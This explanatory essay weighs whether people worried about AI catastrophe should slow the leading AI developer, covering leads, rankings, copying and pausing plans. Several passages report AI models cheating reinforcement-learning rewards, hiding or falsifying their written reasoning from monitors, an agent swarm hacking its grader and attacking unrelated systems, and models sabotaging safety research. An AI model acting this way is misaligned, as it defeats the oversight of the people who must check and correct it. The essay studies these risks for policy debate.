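# Should people concerned about AI safety weaken a leading AI developer whose caution is uncertain?

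## What would it mean to weaken the leading AI developer?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some people, including many who work at those companies, think a capable enough system could cause a catastrophe. Weakening the leading developer means deliberately slowing it more than its rivals. Someone who fears a catastrophe might want to do this if the leader seems careless. But slowing one company does not stop the others, and the one that takes its place may be no more careful. Outsiders often know even less about that company than about the leader. Private citizens deciding where to work, campaign groups choosing a target and governments drafting laws all face this problem.

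The *leader* is whichever developer has the most capable AI at a given time. The *runner-up* is the developer that would lead if the current leader stopped. The *lead* is the time the runner-up would need to reach the leader's current capability. A company can be well ahead on test scores and still have a lead of only weeks if its rival is improving fast.

*Weakening*, or handicapping, covers any deliberate act that slows the leader more than its rivals. Examples include a lawsuit that ties up the leader's money and a campaign that persuades its researchers to quit. A rule that formally applies to every developer can also be a handicap if lawmakers set its threshold at a level only the leader has reached. Funding a rival shortens the lead, but it doesn't count as weakening because it doesn't slow the leader.

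*Caution* is how much speed or profit a developer will actually give up to lower the risk of catastrophe. A company can publish essays about the dangers of AI and employ a large safety team without being cautious in this sense. A developer's caution is so uncertain mainly because it may not yet have faced the most serious conflicts between safety and speed.

### The catastrophe and the race

The central fear is loss of control: that developers will build a system more capable than people, with aims its makers did not intend, and will be unable to correct it or shut it down. In the worst versions humanity does not survive. (Other people worry more about what humans might do with such a system, from cyberattacks to seizing power.)

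*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside those two American companies. Their accounts show why the fear is no longer only theoretical. One worry concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it passes a test. As models improve, they get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety guardrails. A second worry concerns monitoring. Developers used to rely on models writing out their reasoning step by step, so that a person or a program could check it for signs of trouble. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes leave the reasoning out or write a misleading version of it. The sources are anonymous, but senior people have said similar things in public. Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job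 is to make models do what their makers intend, wrote in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

The usual explanation for why AI developers don't slow down is that they are in a race. A company that tests a model for longer or holds it back spends its own time and money, while much of the benefit goes to others. The first company to reach a new capability can expect to attract customers, investors and sought-after researchers, and it can use the new model to help build the next one. Each developer therefore has a reason to hurry if it expects the others to hurry, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

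Leading AI developers show outward signs of hurry. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. When Google's flagship model was delayed in the summer, Meta's head of AI publicly mocked the company with "gemini who?" (Fortune, 2026). Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that they expect executives to put profit before safety. The companies dispute this. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

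### Who leads in late 2026

Public rankings are the obvious way to identify the leading developer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from all the main developers, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second with about 62, since *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it five points above an earlier OpenAI model that had scored 57. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third with 61, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

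This order was only days old. On 27 October, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was first with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. The next day Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, as the firm announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By 9 November Anthropic was first again with Fable 5.2, and on 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra moved OpenAI past Google into second. The top position had gone from Anthropic to Google and back in about two weeks.

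Anyone who tried to pick the runner-up in early September would probably not have picked Google. On 3 September its best model ranked tenth on the same firm's index, and Fortune found many industry insiders asking whether the company could still catch up. Gemini 4 Argon came out less than four weeks later and scored 53 points, compared with 30 for Google's previous full-size model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks after that, Google was in the lead.

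The lead also changed hands before 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a list of record-holding models. Among models that answer without reasoning at length first, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record from March 2023 until February 2024. The record then changed companies five times by October 2024, passing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Some of the movement comes from changes in how the models are measured rather than from changes in the models themselves. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The firm then replaced one test with a harder version and added another test, and it scored both models at 53 on the revised index. The next revision moved Google's Gemini 4 Argon from a tie with GPT-6 Astra in September to seven points behind it in late October.

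Which developer leads also depends on the ranking. In the second half of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had the top model in at least one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields they consider most valuable for advanced AI, such as chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Gemini 4 Carbon held first place in the week of 16 to 22 November and Fable 5.2 was only seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. Such votes measure what users prefer rather than what a model can do, so they are weak evidence about who would first build something dangerous.

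The larger problem is that all these rankings cover only models that people outside the companies can use. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the people who spoke to Mills. There is public evidence of this too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Nobody outside the companies can compare the strength of these systems with each other or with any unreleased models Google has.

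Staff at both companies are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they do, public rankings will become a less and less reliable guide to which company leads. A developer that withholds its best model because it thinks the model is unsafe could fall below a less careful rival with a weaker model. Someone who relied on the rankings to weaken the leader would then target the less careful company by luck and leave the real leader alone. But if the less careful company were ahead and withheld its best model, that person would target the careful company instead, because it had released its own.

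Lawsuits, laws and boycotts also take months or years to have any effect, and because the lead is unstable, the company they were aimed at may be second or third by then.

### Companies and countries

People use "the race" to mean two contests. One is between companies, and nearly all of the front-runners are American. The other is between the United States and China, and its "leader" is the country whose developers have the most capable AI.

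The gap between the countries looks wider than the gap between the top companies. In the late-October ranking from Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46 points, 12 behind the leader, while one point separated Anthropic from OpenAI. No Chinese model made the top 20 in the Arena vote that IT之家 summarised. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests used in the ranking, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. Points also do not convert directly into months, and estimates of the American lead in time vary.

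Slowing the leading company has different effects from slowing the leading country. If a court order slowed Anthropic alone, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead within weeks, and the American position would barely change. A law that slowed every American developer by the same amount would leave their ranking unchanged but shrink the country's lead over China. A person can consistently favour one and oppose the other, and many arguments about "slowing the leader" go wrong because one side means companies and the other means countries.

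### Four effects of one act

Suppose the leader is on course to build a dangerously capable system in 12 months and the runner-up in 15, and someone sets the leader back two months without affecting the runner-up. The setback has two effects. It delays the world's first dangerous system until month 14, and it shrinks the lead from three months to one.

Suppose instead that the act delays the leader by five months. The leader would then finish in month 17, but the runner-up gets there in month 15, so the world gains only three months. In general, if *L* is the lead, *d* the delay to the leader and *s* any delay that spills over to the runner-up, the first dangerous system arrives later by the smaller of *d* and *L* + *s*. Spillover can be considerable, because developers learn from each other's published research and released models, and a slower leader gives the rest less to copy. Without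 spillover, though, slowing the leader alone can't delay the first dangerous system by more than the lead, so it gains little time when the lead is short.

The five-month case also shows the third effect, a change in who finishes first. In practice nobody knows the finishing dates, so weakening the leader only makes it less likely to finish first and makes each of its competitors more likely to. Whether this helps depends on how careful each developer is. If the two front-runners would run the same risk of catastrophe with the same system, which of them finishes first makes no difference to safety.

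The fourth effect is that developers will change their behaviour, which the arithmetic so far has left out. A leader that has lost two months may cut its testing short to make up the time, or may decide it needs to earn some trust. The runner-up may see first place within reach and speed up. A company that watches a rival get into trouble after publishing worrying test results may publish fewer of its own. A public fight over one developer could also persuade a government to regulate all of them, or convince it that the safety argument is a cover for commercial rivalry.

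A single act can have both good and bad results across these four effects. Delay is generally good in the eyes of someone who fears a catastrophe, provided that somebody uses the extra time. A smaller lead is a loss if the leader would have used its margin to slow down near the end, but matters little if it would have raced to the finish anyway. The change of winner could be good or bad, and so could the change in behaviour, which is the hardest of the four to predict and might outweigh the rest. Whether to weaken the leader depends on the combined effect, which may differ between a lawsuit and a limit on chips, or between a lead of two weeks and one of a year.

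### Three positions

People who worry about AI catastrophe favour three broad approaches. Some want to help the most careful developer stay ahead. Anthropic, the best-known example, has long justified building frontier AI by arguing that it is better to have safety-minded companies at the front than to leave it to others. A second group wants to weaken the leader, directly or by building up a competitor. Elon Musk has described OpenAI, which he helped to found in 2015, as a counterweight to Google. A third group would restrict all developers alike. It includes OpenAI's chief scientist, who has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and the insiders who told Mills that companies should stop training new models altogether. These positions can overlap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written in favour of pacing development across the whole frontier.

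## How does a lead make caution possible, and how much is it worth?

People who want a careful developer to stay ahead usually want it to use its lead to slow down and work on safety, which is known as *spending a lead*. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop making its models more capable for a few months, put its researchers and computers to work on safety, and start again while still in first place. A company level with its rivals would fall behind if it did the same.

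### Spending a lead step by step

The plan relies on AI doing much of the safety work, because a few months of human research would probably not be enough. So the leader keeps up its pace at first, while its models are too weak to escape human control and of limited use as researchers. During this period it protects the models against theft and builds tests for bad behaviour.

In the next stage, the models speed up research a good deal. They are also capable enough that one with hidden aims could do serious harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research or planting its own aims in its successor. The company keeps scaling (training more capable models), monitors the models closely and uses them for as much safety work as it can.

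The company stops scaling once its models can do nearly everything a human safety researcher does. A model with that ability may still do the work badly or dishonestly, so the company spends the pause testing and retraining its existing models until it can trust what they produce. After it resumes scaling, it may let the AI systems direct most of the research, since people would be too slow to keep up. If those systems have the wrong aims, handing them the research means losing control, so the company needs to rule out wrong aims before the pause ends.

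A company can get more safety research out of the same lead by pausing later. Suppose its lead allows a three-month pause. If it pauses when AI doubles the speed of safety research, it gets six months' worth of work. If it waits until AI makes that research five times faster, it gets fifteen months' worth. Later models also resemble the dangerous ones more closely, so what researchers learn from them is more likely to carry over. But the company must run riskier systems before it pauses. If it can't contain them, it has to pause sooner, with less help from AI.

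The leader also has reason to keep part of its lead in reserve. If it pauses until the runner-up catches up, any further precaution will put it behind, and its newly trusted AI systems will have no time to be careful with the models they build next. It also can't see its rival's unreleased models, so its estimate of its lead could be wrong by weeks. A company with a four-month lead might therefore plan to pause for three months. It could shorten the pause if a rival turned out to be closer than expected, or extend it if it discovered that its own models were deceiving it.

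A more drastic option is for the leading company to stop scaling for good and let a rival overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever is ahead. Governments might also take the danger more seriously if a leader gave up its position because of it. But the new leader might ignore the research or apply it badly, and few chief executives would agree to the plan.

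### The argument against slowing too early

If extra time is more valuable when dangerous systems are close than it is now, a leader can waste its lead by slowing down too soon. A careful company that paused today would delay the first dangerous system by no more than its lead, and it would be behind by the time dangerous systems arrived. An agreement among all the leading companies to slow down now has a milder form of the same problem, because it uses up their lead over everyone outside the agreement. Part of the delay may also be lost, because chips and research ideas accumulate during a pause and can make progress faster than usual when it ends. This shortens the period when extra time matters most.

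A lawsuit or boycott against the leading company slows it whenever the action happens to take effect, and the company can't save the lost months for later. Slowing every developer equally avoids this problem because nobody's lead shrinks.

The argument depends on rivals continuing at their own pace after the leader stops, and they may not. Rivals learn from the leader which expensive projects succeed. If no leader had shown that the next, much larger training run works, investors might be slower to fund one. The political effect of stopping could also matter more than the size of the lead. When a company warns about AI while building it, people can reply that it can't be very worried. They would find it harder to dismiss a company that had given up a lot to stop.

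"Too early" also means something different in late 2026 than it did a few years ago. The case for waiting was strongest when AI was little help to researchers. Models now help to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, which puts them much closer to the point at which the plan is to stop. But skill in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, doesn't guarantee skill in safety research, where there is often no way to check the results.

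### Other reasons to want a careful company near the front

A careful company can do some good without a lead. It can spend its revenue on safety research. Other companies can copy its security measures and testing methods, which is much easier than inventing their own, and its employees gain experience they can take into government or to other developers. The largest benefit would come from a lead of several months, which would let the company use its AI to do a great deal of safety research before anyone else has a comparable system.

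Critics say such a company only makes the race faster. Supporters of this approach reply that it can stay competitive without releasing anything stronger than its rivals have already released. That reply no longer applies to Anthropic, whose public models have topped the rankings for much of the autumn.

The harder problem is knowing whether to trust the developer with a lead. Until AI is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, a company can always argue that it must move as fast as possible now to have influence later. A careful company and a reckless one would both make this argument, and until then they would behave in much the same way. Anyone who helps a developer stay ahead is therefore betting on what its leaders will do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

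### What an extra month might be worth

Few people have tried to put numbers on any of this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives one AI safety researcher's judgements. His plans run from the most political will to the least:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability.
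- Plan B has the US government secure one to three years.
- Plan C has a leading company use its own lead of two to nine months, ending in a quick and possibly "janky" handover to AI.
- Plan D has almost no support from the company's leadership. A small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.

A fifth case, Plan E, involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

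If Plan E means no lead and Plan A means a 120-month lead, those two figures roughly imply that the risk falls by 68 percentage points over 120 months, an average of just under 0.6 points a month. But the first months are probably worth more than the last, so the value of an extra month depends heavily on how quickly the benefit declines. If each month removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, about 2%, then extending a lead from three months to four is worth 1.4 points. If instead each doubling of the lead is worth the same amount, and a one-month lead leaves the risk at 75%, that extra month is worth about 4 points.

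In the previous section's example, someone sets the leader back and its lead shrinks from three months to one. Under the same three curves, the loss is about 1, 3 or 16 percentage points. Nobody knows which curve is right, so Greenblatt's figures can support almost any view of how much a short lead matters. All three estimates also attribute the whole difference between Plans A and E to time. Plan A also has far more effort and cooperation behind it, so the value of time alone is probably lower.

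The value of a lead also depends on how likely the leader is to use it for caution, because a lead that is never used that way does nothing for safety. If an outsider thinks there is a one in four chance that the leader would stop, an extra month is worth a quarter of the value shown on the curve.

The numbers reflect a disagreement about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it's easy, a company can do it without a lead, and if it takes decades of work even at AI speeds, a three-month lead won't help. A short lead matters most between these extremes, when a few months decide whether someone finishes the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a slower path in 2026, wants far more time than any company's lead could provide. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with him, describe the aim as replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower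 and more open development.

### How long leads are now

The measured gaps between the top American companies are only weeks long. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. On that index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it 23 days later. Anthropic took eight weeks to pass GPT-5.2. In February and March 2026, Google took two weeks to take first place from OpenAI, and OpenAI took it back two weeks later. The error ranges are wide enough that most of these changes could be ties. The order changed just as quickly in the autumn.

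Release dates are an imperfect measure of a lead, because a company may have finished its model long before releasing it. But gaps of two to eight weeks between releases are shorter than the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes. A company with a three-week lead that kept one week in reserve would have two weeks to find out whether its AI could be trusted.

The American lead over China is longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 until early 2026, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come mostly from Chinese companies. Between January and May 2026, these models were four months behind the best closed models on the same index.

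The gap may be wider in the skills that matter most to safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are.

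Most of these figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. What matters here is how long the follower will take to catch up, and the two can differ a lot. The analyst scaling01 calculated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July. Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier. But Anthropic had launched a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. If their recent trends continued, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, would each need nearly nine months from that launch to match it. The trend for China as a whole implied 11 months.

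That forecast is shaky. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index, and a trend line can't predict a breakthrough. The forecast is still a reason to think that the usual figures understate the American lead, and unreleased models are another. Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the launch. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but scaling01 suspects that American companies have been holding back more.

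A single American company would struggle to carry out the plan, because its nearest American rival would pass it within weeks. The leading American companies might have time if they all stopped at once. Weakening one of them therefore destroys little usable lead while its rivals are this close. It would destroy more if that company got far ahead of the others, which could happen because a developer with the best AI and the most chips can use both to speed up its own research.

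### How copying shortens a lead

Followers catch up partly by learning what the leader has done. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with a fraction of the computing power. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and rivals who hear that something works know where to put their effort. Copying still takes time. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months.

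Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The companies had been doing it since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quoted the agencies' conclusion that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Just Security reported.

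The agencies' accusation doesn't establish how much distillation helps, and better evidence on that is patchy. Epoch AI looked at smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1 model. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Small distilled models lose a lot of the original's ability, and distilled models may also do well on particular tests while being weaker in general. Copying answers also doesn't fully replace the expensive trial-and-error training that produces strong reasoning.

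Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company match a rival with several times more computing power. The leading American companies have about ten times as much as many Chinese ones, so distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. It could still weaken policies that aim to preserve the American lead. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) noted that it could undercut American limits on chip sales, since Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models instead of building everything themselves. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, was more optimistic, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

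A leader can also learn from its followers, especially when they publish their work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

A follower that relies on distilling the leader's models slows down when there is nothing new to distil. If the leader stopped scaling and kept its best model to itself, such a follower might approach the leader's last public model and then make much slower progress. The leader would then lose less of its lead by pausing than the measured gap suggests. This works only against rivals that rely heavily on copying. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all advance without copying one another, so it offers little protection against the leader's closest rivals.

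### Whether leaders spend their leads

To use a lead for caution, a company has to stop or slow training more capable models while it is ahead, and use the time for safety. Keeping a finished model from the public isn't enough by itself, because the company can still use the model internally to build the next one. Its lead may even grow, since rivals can't distil a model they can't access.

Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell the difference from outside. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 as part of its Glasswing project, and a similar model, Claude Fable 5, followed in June. Scaling01 thinks Fable 5 was probably a smaller version with extra safety training. If so, Anthropic gave up some sales and time for safety. But delaying a release doesn't pause development, and Anthropic had only a small lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after the Mythos Preview launch, and it scored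 159 on Epoch AI's index. Scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview was 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

Mills reported a security delay to part of a recent Anthropic model's training. The delay comes closer to the plan, because it slowed development itself. Better security is part of the preparation the plan calls for, but the delay was much shorter than a pause lasting months at the point where AI can do most safety research.

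Neither episode is much evidence of what a leader would do at that point, because a company that means to stop later and one that never means to stop would both still be scaling today. Even a sincere company may decide that a pause is no longer worthwhile if its lead is only a few weeks by then, particularly if it promised to slow down only while it was well ahead.

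## What is the case for weakening a leader?

Some outsiders doubt that a leader's lead is worth protecting, because outsiders can't tell whether the leader would ever use it for safety. Critics have given five reasons why the world might be safer with a slower leader or a smaller lead. Few of these critics call for weakening a developer outright, and most want the leader to change course or governments to stop treating AI as a race to win. But if the critics are right, an outsider could reasonably go further and try to slow the leader down.

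Much of the criticism concerns Anthropic, though most of the reasoning would apply just as well to OpenAI or Google in the same position.

### A lead that goes unspent

A company's lead doesn't protect anyone if the company never slows down. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race ahead, use its lead for safety research and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

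Other critics doubt that Anthropic would pause even with a longer lead. Some early backers believed it had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, but it now does so routinely. It also dropped from its safety policy an early commitment to plan for a pause. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

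Anthropic's best reply came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company has also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public for now. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission.

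The training delay is the best evidence of the three because it slows development, not just sales. It is hard to judge how much the delay sets Anthropic back, because outsiders don't know when the training would otherwise have started, and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may work on its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). A company with a lead of a few weeks can wait 14 days and stay in front. It would lose that lead by waiting 90 days unless its rivals waited too, so even a sincere company would need a law or an agreement.

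If the critics are right that the leader will never pause, its lead isn't worth protecting, but it doesn't follow that slowing it would make the world safer. Acting on their prediction can also help make it true, because a shorter lead makes a pause less likely.

### The leader as pace-setter

A leader may also speed up everyone behind it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI knowledge is "leaky", so when a leader accelerates, its competitors often do too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI said little about the methods behind its o1 model, but rivals still copied it, and DeepSeek released its own version four months after o1.

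Arbel and Tokson think that o1 also changed the basis of competition. Until then, much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and money. o1 showed how much companies could gain from better methods, an area where Chinese developers could innovate instead of just following. A leader can therefore make its own advantages less important by showing another way to make progress.

Investors also follow the leader. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google reorganised its AI research, and Chinese companies put far more money into large language models. Slowing OpenAI in 2021 might also have slowed several other companies.

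Such spillover makes weakening a leader more effective. If the leader is one month ahead, setting it back six months gains the world only one month, but the gain rises to three months if the runner-up also loses two.

Amodei accepts part of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team and left in 2026, goes further in an open letter to former colleagues. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Anthropic believes it must stay ahead because no other company will take the right precautions. Zarkesh thinks this belief has sped up the race and made it harder for the companies to cooperate.

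The best reply is that no single company sets the pace any more. A leader had the most influence when nobody else knew whether large language models would work or sell. Now the top three companies are within weeks of each other, and each can show investors and researchers what is possible. If Anthropic stopped, Google and OpenAI would still compete with each other. Some of Anthropic's researchers might also join them and bring what they know.

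People can easily overestimate how much a leader speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI. If competition causes a company to release a product three months early, dangerous AI doesn't necessarily arrive three months sooner, because the research behind the product was already under way. An early release can also alert governments sooner. Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson's own counterexamples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads last because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to write down. Frontier AI is easier to copy, but it too needs enormous data centres.

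### Time, whoever leads

Another argument for slowing the leader is that safety researchers and governments are behind, and any delay gives them time to catch up. This argument doesn't require judging which developer is more careful. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, addressed to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) and safety researchers, calls slowing down one of the "most effective and robust" ways to reduce the risk.

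Amodei once rejected this argument but now largely accepts it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

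Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. AI has sped up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. If he is right, even a delay of a month or two would be long relative to the time left.

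Weakening one company can't provide an extra year or two, though, because its rivals are only weeks behind. Researchers could run some useful experiments in those weeks, but governments could do very little. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a new Congress would probably need many months to pass a law on the pace of AI.

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would not slow down too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This objection is weak against slowing one American company, since another American company would take its place within weeks, but much stronger against slowing all of them for a year, which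 is longer than most estimates of the American lead. The objection therefore gets stronger as the delay gets longer and more useful.

It also assumes that China would never agree to slow down. Amodei's plan includes negotiating with China, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but it shows that the two governments can cooperate on some AI risks.

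AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists many ways to gain time without choosing a company to weaken. They include reducing AI funding overall, moving researchers away from the riskiest kinds of work, and halting certain systems until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

### Power in one company's hands

A large lead could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. Advanced systems could design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. Once AI could improve itself, a leading project might have millions of superhuman systems working in parallel under a handful of executives or officials.

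People who seize power have usually needed the obedience of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. AI could do much of their work instead. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that automation also reduces the economic value of human labour and gives more power to small groups with large AI workforces.

The danger could grow gradually or suddenly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a gradual route in which a company or country gains a small lead and keeps reinforcing it. Governments may not notice in time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* points out that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do. It argues that the United States needs a predictable balance of power between AI companies and the state, and cites the dispute between Anthropic and the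 Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as a sign that no such balance exists.

This is the clearest case for weakening the leader in particular, because the danger comes from the gap between the leader and everyone else. Slowing every developer equally would leave that gap in place. A strong runner-up could defend against the leader's AI, expose its plans or serve as an alternative supplier to a government.

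At present the lead is probably too short for any company to dominate its rivals. But the same lead would matter more if progress sped up. If AI takes over the research and makes it ten times faster, a four-week lead could amount to most of a year's progress at today's pace. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, while rivals start improving their own systems in the same way.

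80,000 Hours lists other objections: power might stay widely distributed without special effort, attempts to prevent concentration might backfire, and concentration could reduce other risks from AI, for example because a dominant developer would have nobody to race against. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* also doubts that the first people to hold this power would keep it, but that is little reassurance if they lose it to someone worse.

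Some measures limit a leader's power without slowing the leader down. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. Outside inspectors could also check whether a company is building secret loyalties into its models. Weakening the leader is a less precise way to limit its power, and the result depends heavily on who does it. If a government crippled a company and took over its models, the government would then hold the concentrated power.

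This worry also conflicts with the plan to use a lead for a pause. A careful company needs to be months ahead to pause safely, but a lead of that length might let a less scrupulous company seize power. Someone who takes both the worry and the plan seriously would want a lead long enough for a safe pause but too short to seize power with, and nobody knows whether such a length exists.

### How a careful company can make the race respectable

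The last argument applies to leaders with a reputation for caution. When a company warns of catastrophe and builds frontier AI anyway, it may persuade people that the race is in responsible hands. Safety researchers who would never work for a reckless company may join a careful one, and their work can speed up AI development. For instance, training models on human feedback was partly a safety project, but it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

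Critics also say a careful company ends up resisting the rules it ought to want. It may struggle to attract the investors and ambitious staff it needs if it says too forcefully that nobody should be building this technology. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove parts of a safety bill, SB 1047, including powers to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators made most of the changes it wanted. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. Legislators may have taken Anthropic's objections more seriously because of its reputation for safety.

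Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf argues that Amodei asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring testing it already does. Karpf also distrusts the plan to place outside evaluators inside the company, arguing that if they earn much less than its staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Without government enforcement, Karpf adds, they could end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

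In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's reassuring tone and complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Such reassurance matters more coming from Amodei than from someone who has never taken the danger seriously.

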